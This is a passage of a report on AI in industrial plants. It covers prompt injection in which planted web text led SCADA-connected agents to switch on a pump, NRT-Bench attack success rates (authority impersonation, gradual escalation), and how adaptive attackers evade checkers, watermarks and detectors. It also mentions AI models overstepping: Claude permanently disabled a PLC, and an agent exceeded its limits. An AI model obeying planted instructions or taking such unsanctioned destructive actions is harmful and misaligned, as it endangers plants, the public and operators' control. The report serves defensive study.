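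A programming assistant drafts PLC code from a plain-language description. The review *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) describes an earlier project in which GPT models wrote such code for pipelines and manufacturing plants. The code often failed to compile and lacked safety components, and in some cases prompt injection introduced unsafe commands.

Code that fails to compile is less of a problem because it never runs. A tank program with a false stop level of 5 metres does compile, and once it is in the controller, it keeps running long after the conversation that produced it. The review also describes a system that combines a language model with formal verification, software that proves whether a program has stated properties. The system raised the share of successfully generated programs from 50% to 72%. Verification would catch the false stop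 level only if an engineer had stated that the pump must never run above 4 metres.

The most direct demonstrations involving agents connected to live systems come from a blogger who writes about OT security. In July 2025, *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (veganmosfet, 2025) tested an open-source connector that gives an AI assistant read and write access to WinCC, a Siemens SCADA product. Hidden instructions made the assistant operate a mock-up of the SCADA system without the user intending it. In November, veganmosfet (2025) built a simple agent that could fetch web pages, read files and use a SCADA connector. When the agent fetched a page containing planted text, it switched on a pump. The blogger tried several models and reports that all of them failed.

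These are one person's tests on mock-ups, with an agent kept simple so that even small models could run it. They show that an attack can get from a web page to a pump, but not how often it would succeed against a commercial product with its own safeguards. Newer models may also resist such attacks better. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a large red-teaming competition in which the weakness persisted across model families, though attacks did not transfer easily between open-source and leading commercial models. An attack prepared on an open-source model may therefore not work unchanged on a plant's commercial model.

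In plants that use several agents, an attack on one may also affect the others. In the simulated robot team of *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), harmful actions could spread from the attacked agent to teammates that had received no planted text. Giving each agent its own call to the model reduced the spread, but a crafted prompt could still pass through the agents' shared memory.

### Why a security advisory may miss the problem

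Neither of the blogger's tests revealed a flaw in WinCC itself. The connector came from an independent project and passed on the model's commands, as its users would want. A security advisory normally tells operators which version of a product is faulty and which version fixes it, but there may be no fixed version of a model that sometimes follows planted instructions.

CISA therefore advises operators to ask vendors to disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, in addition to the usual vulnerabilities. Operators should also be able to switch AI features off. Without a contract term requiring this disclosure, a lack of advisories about an industrial assistant is weak evidence that it resists prompt injection.

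### Models in a simulated nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a text-based simulation of a nuclear plant run by five AI agents, including a senior operator, a reactor operator and a safety adviser. In each run, one language model played all five roles. An attacker had up to ten messages to make the plant lose one of six critical safety functions, and saw a summary of the effect after each message. The attacker could disguise the messages as outside notices, requests from management, vendor advisories or the output of another AI agent. Whether a function was lost was determined by the simulator, so the result did not depend on anyone's judgement of the text.

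With messages generated afresh for each model, the attacks succeeded in 23.7% of 574 sessions against OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and 37.5% against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The rates varied with the approach:

| Attacker's approach | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as someone with authority | 37.8% | 54.2% |
| Escalating gradually | 29.2% | 50.3% |
| Claiming urgency | 18.9% | 34.5% |
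| Trying to extract hidden instructions | 9.0% | 10.6% |

The most successful approaches are those that con artists use on people. A filter for odd-looking commands would do little to stop a polite message that claims to come from the plant manager.

The team also replayed 149 recorded sessions against these two models and two open models. The attacks succeeded much less often, in 8.7% to 12.1% of sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from the worse of the two commercial models to the best of all four. Recorded messages cannot be adapted to a model's replies, which probably explains part of the drop, although the two sets of sessions also differed in other ways. An operator who tests an assistant only with a fixed list of known attacks may get too favourable a result.

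In the replay, 50 sessions defeated at least one of the four models and none defeated all four. If the models had failed independently at their measured rates, we would expect similar counts, about 55 and practically none respectively. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have nearly separate weaknesses, and suggest that a panel of different models, each with a veto, might block far more attacks. The case for mixing models is weaker than it looks, because the researchers also ran each model with a single random seed, and the same model might fail in different sessions on another run.

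Ten extra safeguard rules, such as requiring two agents to agree on important actions, reduced the attackers' success rate against GPT-5.4-mini from 27.1% to 20.2%. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 36.4% to 38.5%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Lee and colleagues suspect that Claude more often wrote its actions as free text, which the rules could not classify.

The simulator is abstract, and all four models are small by current standards. Real nuclear plants also have human operators and independent shutdown systems, whereas here a fixed set of rules stood in for the human who approved important actions. We can therefore use the percentages to compare models and attack methods, but not to estimate the risk at an actual plant.

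### When the check uses the same false evidence

Engineers can let a model propose actions and have ordinary software calculate each action's physical effect and decide whether to allow it. *SiLR* (2026) tested this arrangement in simulation against attacks that included planted instructions to use an aggressive setting and a false report that all readings were normal. None of the 60 attack episodes succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 6%. The software rejected many more proposals when the model had received planted instructions, so the model seems to have often proposed what the attacker wanted.

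But the checker in *SiLR* recalculated violations from the simulator, which always contains the true state of the system. A real plant's checker has to rely on sensors and records. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, studied what happens when those are false too, using a simulated 123-bus feeder with 26 solar installations. The operator limits the installations' output to keep the voltage at or below 105% of its normal value, and an agent or other software asks to relax the limits.

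Suppose the voltage is at 104.5% and a request would raise it by one percentage point, to an unsafe 105.5%. If false data from the solar units lowers the estimated voltage to 103.5%, the agent and the checker both calculate a result of 104.5% and classify the request as safe. The checker adds no assurance because it uses the same false estimate as the agent. A reading from a customer's electricity meter, which reaches the operator by another channel, would still show the true voltage of 104.5% and expose the danger.

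Xia tested 1,654 requests, all close to the limit. Under a stealthy attack, a checker that included conventional bad-data detection approved 95% of the unsafe requests. A second checker, which recalculated the result from independent meter readings, approved 3.1% of them but also rejected 22% of the safe requests. When the attacker adapted to the second checker, that checker approved 20% of the unsafe requests. Requests further from the limit would be easier to judge, so these rates don't represent everyday operation.

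Xia then had Claude models propose the actions. The models often compared the estimate with independent meters without being told to, but an injected note or an error in the network records could still lead them to approve unsafe requests. The enforced checker blocked nearly all of these requests. When the models could call the checker as a tool, they did so in 93% to 100% of episodes, and making its use compulsory did not reduce violations further. The checker had missed the remaining violations.

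A check can fail without any attacker if the records contain errors. Xia cites an earlier system, TwinGridShield, whose rate of unsafe approvals rose to 30% when the records overstated the capacity of power lines by 20%.

### What national agencies advise

CISA and its partner agencies wrote in December 2025 that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their reason is that models can hallucinate, or invent plausible but false answers. They list prompt injection separately, as a security risk, so the warning would still apply even if someone found a complete defence against injection. It is less clear whether the warning covers a model's advice that staff approve out of habit.

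In May 2026, agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The guidance tells organisations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out an agent that can change the tank's set points. Yet the guidance opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure. It mainly addresses office IT and refers readers to CISA's principles for OT.

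The guidance gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and has wide permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and also to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. In a related pattern, which the guidance calls the "confused deputy", someone with few privileges gets a trusted agent to do what they could not do themselves. The resulting records look legitimate because the agent was entitled to act. At a waterworks, investigators might find only that the agent had changed a set point, with no sign of who had prompted it. The agencies recommend keeping agents away from their own logs, and CISA adds that an AI system's actions should appear under a separate identity.

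Later publications are narrower. On 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations that use agents in cyber defence to monitor the agents live and be able to halt them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduced Stormbreaker, a testbed for testing language models and agents in power systems and other OT. Such tests matter partly because an agent can exceed its limits without an attacker, as OpenAI says happened at the Medicare portal.

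### Is an assistant that only reads harmless?

A read-only assistant cannot send commands, and a person has to approve every change. This removes the fastest route to damage and is a good reason to prefer such an assistant to a connected agent, but the assistant can still be more dangerous than an outdated manual.

Some assistants that seem only to read data can also send it out. An assistant that searches the web transmits its search terms, so an attacker's text might induce it to include details of the plant's network in a query. *The Claws in Plain Sight* is about such disclosures. An assistant with no outside connection avoids this problem.

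The larger doubt is whether the person who approves the changes will catch the AI's mistakes. CISA warns that staff who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and may misread the AI's output. CISA gives no figures for how often this happens, and the rate surely depends on the staff, their workload and how often the assistant has been right before.

The nuclear simulation offers indirect evidence that advice alone can change an outcome. Its safety adviser could report to the other agents but not veto their actions. In normal operation with all ten extra rules, adding the adviser to the GPT-5.4-mini team cut the attackers' successes from 15 sessions in 72 to one. In an accident without the extra rules, adding the adviser raised successes from 17 to 29. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the adviser was associated with fewer successes in three of four settings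 and more in the fourth. The advice went to language models, which may follow it more or less readily than people do, so the test does not measure how often a human operator would accept a bad recommendation.

A human check can also fail in the same way as Xia's first checker. A technician who doubts the advice about the tank may open the ticket the assistant cites, find the claim about the faulty sensor and feel reassured. The check is useful only if it uses evidence the attacker could not have altered. CISA suggests training staff to test an AI's output against other instruments and their own senses. Here that could mean reading the pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank, or opening the hatch and looking. Nobody will do this for every answer, and the assistant would save little labour if they did, but it is a reasonable rule for any advice to change a set point or ignore an alarm.

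## Do general-purpose AI models help attackers or defenders of plants more?

General-purpose AI models probably help attackers of plants more than defenders for now, because operators cannot repair flaws as fast as models can find them. An intruder can use a language model even if the plant has none, as the attackers in Monterrey did. In tests, recent models have completed attacks on simulated industrial networks and moved real equipment, though mostly with no one trying to stop them. The same models have also helped defenders work faster, chiefly in finding flaws and rehearsing attacks.

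### AISI's cyber ranges

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to complete a long series of steps. One range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

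In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck on the range's IT sections, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May, a newer version of the model became the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

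AISI's newest cyber range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network. It contains no industrial equipment, but intruders often reach a plant through its office network. AISI hardened the range with a security firm's help and left no deliberate route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) covers the results, which AISI published on 1 December. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra obtained the target administrator credential in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

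AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, the IT sections that stopped Mythos Preview in April would presumably be a smaller obstacle to the Astra models.

Success on one range does not guarantee success on others. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested AI attack agents on 1,148 automatically built IT ranges and found that they were much better at breaking in than at moving from machine to machine afterward. It appeared in August, before OpenAI released the Astra models.

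### A factory testbed with real controllers

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, had AI models attack an isolated testbed in Virginia with real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models achieved all eight of the firm's attack goals, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In the fastest reported run, a model reached the plant's control equipment little more than 16 minutes after its first break-in.

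The models received the network's address ranges but no engineering documents. One of them found that the SCADA gateway was logged in to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. An intruder who controlled that gateway could send commands to the PLCs and falsify what operators saw on their screens at the same time.

Firewalls, network separation and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. A local setting on the motor blocked a remote start in one run, and a controller at first rejected a stop command. But the models often found another method or route. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done, so the main change was speed.

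InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) adds that the models needed human approval before each exploit or physical action. The test therefore involved a supervised attacker, not a fully autonomous one. Although every goal was achieved, the test also does not show how often a model would achieve each one.

### Adapting an exploit to another controller

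Press reports in September 2026 that AI could exploit flaws in PLCs were based on a narrower test by Forescout, which sells security tools for connected devices. Its researchers already had an exploit for one PLC made by WAGO, which used a flaw catalogued in 2021. They used Claude to adapt the exploit to a similar PLC without the controller's source code. Forescout reports that the adapted exploit ran the researchers' own code on the second PLC without a password.

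A human researcher did much of the work, steering Claude away from dead ends, correcting false leads and supplying missing analysis of the PLC's software. The final stage alone took 8 hours and 32 minutes of model sessions and cost $535.74. After Claude and the researcher solved the main problem, Claude produced two working variations in 12 minutes. It then permanently disabled the PLC while trying to extend the exploit.

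Forescout acknowledges that the same researcher could arguably have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI. Its test is therefore weak evidence that AI already helps experts attack controllers. However, the test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed. An attacker would also need to develop the exploit only once to attack many PLCs of the same type running the same software.

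### What the tests leave out

| Test | Attacker's starting point | Defences present | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Cooling Tower | Already inside the network | None | Active defenders, security tools, any penalty for triggering alerts |
| AISI, Zero Energy | Network connection, no login | Hardened IT and automated security software | Security staff, real users, industrial equipment |
| Booz Allen | Address ranges of the testbed | Firewalls, separated zones, security software | Fully autonomous operation, a working factory's production |
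| Forescout | A PLC, its software and an exploit for a similar model | None around the PLC | The route through a plant's network, a physical process |

None of these tests, as the organisers describe them, required a model to defeat an independent safety system such as our tank's float switch. Human researchers have shown that attacks on safety systems are possible. In earlier work, Forescout's staff used the same 2021 flaw in a scenario where an attacker could override the safety system of a movable bridge, though this took considerable expertise.

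A fast model also cannot speed up the physical process. If an intruder's model reaches the tank's PLC 16 minutes after the break-in and freezes the level reading, the water still takes about 55 minutes to reach the rim. Staff have 71 minutes from the break-in, which may be enough to cut the pump's power if something alerts them. A circuit breaker opens in a fraction of a second, so defenders at a substation may have only those 16 minutes.

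### Is knowledge of the process still scarce?

An attacker who controls a PLC still needs to know which commands would do serious damage. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026 and described many attempts on control systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, Help Net Security's account of the review, argues that few attackers understand the physical process well enough. Anyone can send a command to an exposed controller, but working out which one will wreck the machinery usually takes years of experience in the industry.

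One of the attacks hit an Israeli food producer. The intruder changed valve settings in a refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. The intruder had to understand refrigeration to do this. Building fast16, sabotage software with parts dating from 2005, took even rarer knowledge. The software corrupted engineering simulations, including calculations relevant to nuclear weapons, without giving engineers any sign of a fault.

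Figures from the network company Cato are also consistent with the argument. Between September and November 2025, it counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data through the Modbus protocol, aimed at 14,426 internet addresses. All attempts to write data came from a single machine. Apparently, many people look for industrial equipment but few try to change anything on it. The rest may lack the knowledge, or may not want to cause damage.

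Help Net Security's other main example, ZionSiphon, supports the argument less well. ZionSiphon is malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, and its developers knew roughly what they wanted, which was more chlorine and the highest possible flow and pressure. It failed because an error made it delete itself and because several of its functions were unfinished. Language models are good at programming, so AI might help such attackers fix these problems even if it taught them nothing about water treatment.

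In Monterrey, Claude recognised an industrial gateway that the attackers might have overlooked, which some people cite as evidence that models can supply the missing process knowledge. Recognising a gateway is useful, but it doesn't tell an attacker which valve settings will destroy a compressor. A model can explain the general principles of refrigeration from textbooks. To apply them, an attacker also needs to know how the particular plant is built and which controller address belongs to which valve.

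Some attackers are already collecting that information. The FBI found that a group believed to be linked to Iran had extracted project files, which contain a controller's program and configuration, from exposed PLCs in the United States. A model could help an outsider interpret such files. In Booz Allen's test, a model that had no engineering documents recognized that a protective relay, which trips a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, was critical to safety. It also worked out how to impersonate the device the relay was trying to communicate with.

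Frenos, an OT security company, tested planning ability more directly by giving ten models information about simulated water and power systems and asking for attack plans. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* reports that these models' full success rates were only 17.9% to 31.9%. The models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. An expert might fix these flaws, but a novice, who would need the plan most, might not notice them.

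An attacker can also cause trouble without understanding the process. Claude disabled Forescout's PLC by mistake, and a model used by a real intruder could do the same at a waterworks. If the tank's PLC failed, the pump might stop, and the town would eventually run short of water unless operators switched to manual control. Knowledge of the process matters most to an attacker who wants to destroy expensive equipment or keep the damage hidden.

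### How defenders use the same models

The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to build ALOHA, a system that recreates cyberattacks for training and testing. A person enters a written description of an attack, and ALOHA works out the steps to reproduce it. SIGNAL Media reports that ALOHA works with Caldera, MITRE's free software for rehearsing attacks, and that a complex attack might involve 20 tactics and 100 steps. Defenders can then run the attack on a testbed, change their defences and run it again to see whether the change worked.

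PNNL tried the system on a cyber-physical model of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. The comparison is PNNL's own estimate, and both organisations were describing their own product. PNNL (2026) describes this as "defending against" the attack in three hours, but defending against an attack also requires staff to change the plant's equipment or procedures.

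The work dates from summer 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 4, so a current model might do better. The work also shows how similar defensive and offensive uses are. When one of the laboratory's tools for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, Claude switched to another known method, an ability that would be just as useful to an intruder.

Models can also find previously unknown weaknesses. When AISI let several models examine its own live systems, they found and exploited critical flaws that its staff had not known about and have since fixed. These were ordinary IT systems that AISI could change fairly easily. Intertek (2026), a testing company, had more mixed results in a pilot on program code. The model's false alarms and doubtful findings overwhelmed the security team unless experts sorted them first, and a small waterworks may have nobody to do that.

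Some companies want AI to respond to attacks as well. Alias Robotics, which develops AI tools for cybersecurity, claims in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* that an automated defender reduced AI attackers' success to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup. The defender closed network ports and changed rules during the attack. Closing the wrong port in an office might interrupt someone's email, but at our waterworks it could cut the connection that carries the tank level to the pump's controller. An operator would first have to decide which connections the software may never close.

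### Early access for defenders

AI companies try to give defenders a head start by restricting their strongest models. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a group of defensive partners under Project Glasswing, according to Airbus Protect (2026). Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* names two similar arrangements: OpenAI's Daybreak and Google's offer of its Flash Cyber model to vetted defenders. Approved users can search for flaws with capabilities that are unavailable in the public versions.

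The head start depends partly on how well the public versions refuse to help attackers. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI says it monitors suspicious accounts and restricts them further.

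Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), updated on 28 October, reports that every US provider of leading models it tested now restricts autonomous attacks. But models that refuse to carry out an attack may still be able to find software flaws that an attacker could exploit by other means.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit the head start further because their developers cannot monitor how people use them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), citing AISI, estimates that these models are four to six months behind the leaders and will probably match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. In the Frenos tests, open-weight models were still far behind. The best one produced workable plans in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American open-weight model did so in 5.2%. Yeni Şafak links their gap with commercial models to safeguards, but safeguards would normally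 lower a commercial model's score, so the open-weight models were probably less capable.

### Finding a flaw is not fixing it

A head start of a few months is valuable to a company that can update its software the same day. The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA, had similar conditions. Teams in its 2025 final built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. The systems had the source code and could test a patch by rebuilding the program. A plant operator usually has neither the source code of its PLCs nor the right to change it, so it has to wait for the vendor to supply a patch.

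After the vendor delivers a patch, the operator has to wait for a chance to install it. Suppose a plant stops for maintenance once a year, and an early-access programme finds a flaw in its controllers at a random point between two stops. Even if the vendor finished a patch the same day, the average wait would be six months. If open-weight models caught up after six months, half of such flaws would still be unpatched, and attackers could use them. If the models caught up after four months, two-thirds would still be unpatched.

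A vendor's patch can help attackers before plants install it. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports experts' view that attackers can use AI to examine a patch for clues about the weakness it repairs. This adds little risk for a company that installs the patch at once, but a plant that has to wait for its next shutdown is exposed for longer to attackers who know where to look.

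The NCSC advises organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. That suits an internet-facing office server, but a waterworks cannot stop its pumps every time a model finds a new flaw. It can often reduce the danger without a patch, for example by switching off vulnerable services it does not need, as Forescout suggests for file transfer and web administration on PLCs. Forescout also advises operators to rank flaws by whether an attacker can reach the device and how an attack would affect the process, and to stop dismissing flaws just because they are hard to exploit.

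Looking for flaws can be risky too. A defender who lets a model test a live controller could disable the controller, as Forescout did. Such tests belong on spare equipment or a testbed, which national laboratories have but small towns usually lack.

### Which side gains more?

AI may help attackers more by lowering the cost of attacking rare equipment. Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint told Alspach that an attack that works on only one target can now be worthwhile because it costs "$3 and three minutes" of a model's time. Forescout's experience suggests that PLC exploits cost much more, at least for now. But attackers often don't need an exploit. Doc McConnell, formerly of CISA, expects AI mainly to increase the number and pace of ordinary attacks on exposed equipment and weak passwords.

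Such attacks already succeed without any publicly known help from AI. In the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, and others kept a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. Cybersecurity Dive reports that suspected Iran-linked hackers targeted water utilities in 12 states, forcing some operators to suspend service briefly or deal with sewage floods. If people can do this unaided, a model that speeds up the work could let a small group attack many more sites.

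Defenders have the advantage of knowing their own plant. The engineers at our waterworks can give its drawings, control programs and years of historian data to a model they run themselves, while an attacker has to steal or guess this information. Wieczorek also expects AI to make tailored protection affordable for systems of which only a dozen exist, for which security companies previously had little reason to develop products. Some defences also work however capable the attacker is. For example, a model that scans the internet for PLCs cannot reach a PLC with no internet connection, although an intruder may still get to it through the office network.

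No test has compared the two sides directly. AISI measured what models could do alone on Zero Energy, not how much they would help a human attacker. PNNL measured time saved but didn't measure attacks prevented. A fair comparison would have attackers and defenders work on the same testbed, with and without a model, and record the physical damage each time.

Until someone runs that experiment, the answer depends on how quickly a plant can act on what a model finds. A large power company with its own security staff and a testbed could plausibly gain more than its attackers do. A small waterworks with a default password on an exposed PLC probably gains less than its attackers, because an attacker's model can use the password before anyone acts on the defending model's recommendation to change it.

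## Which technical defences make AI components harder to fool?

Engineers can make a model more resistant to false input, or they can limit what its wrong outputs can do to the plant. There is stronger evidence for limits, because an engineer can check a simple limit by hand and it still holds when an attacker knows about it. The evidence for more resistant models is weaker mainly because few tests let the attacker respond to the defence.

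An adaptive attacker knows about a defence and redesigns the attack to get around it. Suppose engineers train our tank's detector to recognise a frozen level reading. The detector will pass a test that uses another frozen reading, but an intruder who knows about the change will understate the level a little at a time instead.

### Training on falsified readings

Adversarial training adds falsified examples, with correct labels, to a model's training data. In its full form, it looks for the model parameters *θ* that

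minimise the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

where *x* is a set of readings, *δ* the attacker's change to them, *y* the correct label and *L* a measure of how wrong the model *f* is. The maximum gives the attacker the best response to the current model, so the attack has to be recalculated as the model improves. A common shortcut is to prepare the falsified examples once, against some other model.

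In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020) falsified attack records from a small power-system testbed to fool a neural network, then tried them on two other detectors. In the worst settings, F1 averaged over the attack and normal classes fell from 0.67 to 0.51 for a random forest and from 0.66 to 0.46 for a single decision tree. After adding a fifth of the falsified records from those settings to the training data, the team reported scores of 0.76 for the random forest and 0.80 for the decision tree.

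The improvement is smaller than it looks. The scores after retraining appear to be the best across all attack settings, and the best scores before retraining were already 0.74 and 0.69. The random forest improved in every setting, but the decision tree improved substantially in only about 30% of them. Both detectors also performed poorly before retraining. The random forest wrongly flagged 68% of the normal, unaltered test records. Anthi and colleagues did not prepare new attacks against the retrained detectors, and they acknowledge that defenders can hardly anticipate every kind of attack.

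In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) used falsified records to replace the real attack records that most plants lack. They altered attack data from the SWaT water-treatment testbed to produce 112,480 records, added 410,400 normal ones and trained three detectors. They report 95% accuracy on the original attack data, but a program that never raised an alarm would score 88% there. The best detector found 34,060 of 53,900 attack records, or 63%, with no false alarms. A random forest found none, and a decision tree found 31,973 in its best run and 46 in its worst.

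The detectors raised no false alarms, which is impressive, but they were trained on altered versions of the attacks in the test, so they had a good deal of information about those attacks. Mustafa and colleagues tested whether the detectors could find the original attacks, but not whether an intruder could evade detection.

The benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues is more demanding, since its attacker queries the trained detector and adjusts the false readings to its answers. It included two detectors with adversarial training and the same two types without it:

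| Detector and data | Adversarial training | Recall, no evasion | Recall under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, SWaT | No | 85% | 0% | 50% |
| Naive Bayes, SWaT | Yes | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Decision tree, BATADAL | No | 51% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Decision tree, BATADAL | Yes | 59% | 37% | 26% |

Adversarial training did not help naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier. It seems to have helped the decision tree a lot, and it raised the tree's false-alarm rate on unaltered data only slightly, from about 30% to 32%. But under attack, the tree flagged about three-quarters of normal samples and only 37% of attack samples, so an alarm meant that the plant was probably operating normally. The possible error in the benchmark's search, described earlier, could have exaggerated all of these losses. Even so, the results give an operator no reason to rely on adversarial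 training alone.

### Checks against physical laws

An invariant is a relationship that holds whenever a plant works properly. Some invariants concern timing, such as a rule that flow must begin within ten seconds of the pump starting. Others express physical laws. If engineers fit our tank with a second flow meter on its outlet, the readings should satisfy

50 × (change in level) = (inflow − outflow) × time

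to within the instruments' accuracy. Engineers can derive such rules from the plant's design drawings, or use software to find them in historian data. Rules found by software can be accidental or learned from corrupted records, so engineers need to verify them before use, as *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review of detection methods, recommends.

Invariants can only check what a plant measures. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit of SWaT in which invariants found by software flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks. The rest could escape detection by affecting stages without meters or by staying within normal variation. These attackers were not trying to satisfy the invariants, so an adaptive attacker would probably escape detection more often.

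The slow attack on our tank described earlier worked because nobody measured the town's consumption, so engineers had to allow for an error of 15 cubic metres an hour. That let the intruder understate the level by a further 30 centimetres every hour. With an outlet meter and both meters accurate to 1%, the allowance during filling falls to 1.4 cubic metres an hour, or 2.8 centimetres. An intruder who falsifies only the level now needs about 36 hours of filling to gain a metre, instead of just over three. The improvement comes from the extra meter, since the detection method is the same. An intruder who knows the equation has to take over the outlet meter as well or accept the slower attack.

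A check this tight can raise false alarms if its figures are slightly wrong, for example because sediment has reduced the tank's volume. Learned models may cope better with such errors. *BALLAST* (2026) describes a detector that uses violations of conservation laws as inputs and reportedly tolerates errors of 15% in the hydraulic figures. It also cites a demonstration in a working energy installation, where comparing network traffic with physical measurements sharply reduced false alarms.

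### Independent and secretly chosen readings

An extra reading helps most if it reaches the detector through a separate device. The pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank would still give true readings after an intruder had taken over the PLC if the gauge had its own controller and network.

The best evidence comes from Xia's simulated grid, described earlier, because the attacker there knew the defence and adapted to it. The checker with independent meters still blocked most unsafe requests, but it also refused many safe ones.

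Defenders can also hide which readings they check. Suppose ten instruments would each reveal a disturbance if their readings were accurate, and an intruder controls seven of them. If staff choose three at random each day and read them directly, the chance that the intruder controls all three is (7 × 6 × 5) ÷ (10 × 9 × 8), or 29%. The chance that the intruder escapes every check for four days is 0.7%. Checking all ten would expose the intruder on the first day, so secret selection is worthwhile only when a full check is too expensive. It fails if the intruder can find out in advance which instruments staff will check.

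Kravchik and Shabtai found that adding random noise to the detector's input also made evasion harder, because the noise during operation differed from the noise in the attacker's preparations. They give no figures for the gain. An adaptive attacker could prepare against many samples of noise and look for false readings that usually work, but Kravchik and Shabtai do not report testing this.

A moving-target defence keeps changing the system so that an intruder's knowledge becomes outdated. Unnecessary changes are dangerous in a plant, so *BALLAST* proposes using a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real process, to judge whether each change is safe. Safety then depends on the accuracy of the twin and of the readings that keep it up to date.

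### A signal that has to echo

Physical watermarking adds a small secret random signal to the plant's commands and checks for its effect in the readings. Replayed readings contain the effect of an old signal, so they do not match the current one.

Our tank would need a variable-speed pump for this. Let *uₜ* be a random adjustment of plus or minus 10 cubic metres an hour, chosen anew each minute, and *rₜ* the difference between the measured inflow and the inflow planned without it. Over *n* minutes, the detector calculates

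*E* = (1/*n*) × Σ(*uₜ* × *rₜ*) ÷ 10²

*E* is close to 1 if the readings are live and close to 0 if they are a replay. Suppose the flow also varies randomly and independently from minute to minute, with a standard deviation of 10 cubic metres an hour. If each test uses 25 minutes of readings and raises an alarm whenever *E* falls below 0.5, it has about a 0.6% chance of a false alarm and a 4% chance of missing a replay. Running the test continuously would produce one false alarm roughly every three days.

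An intruder who replays old readings to hide an overflow needs about 55 minutes to make the tank overflow, so a 25-minute test is fast enough. Halving the signal to 5 cubic metres an hour would strain the pump less, but the detector would then need 100 minutes to keep false alarms equally rare, and the tank would overflow first. These figures were calculated under simple assumptions, and a real pump that responded slowly would take longer to test.

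An adaptive attacker can get around a watermark in two ways. An intruder who controls the PLC can see the adjusted commands and add the right echo to the false readings. An intruder at the level sensor can subtract a metre from every live reading, which leaves the echo intact. Watermarking therefore shows that readings respond to the current commands, but not that their values are correct.

### Several detectors at once

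An ensemble combines several detectors so that an intruder has to fool more than one. Suppose that each of three detectors misses a concealed attack 30% of the time and that any one of them can raise the alarm. The ensemble misses 2.7% of attacks if the detectors' misses are independent, but still 30% if they all share the same weakness. Letting any one detector raise the alarm also nearly triples the false alarms if these are independent. Requiring two detectors to agree makes independent false alarms very rare, but the ensemble then misses 22% of attacks, even with independent misses.

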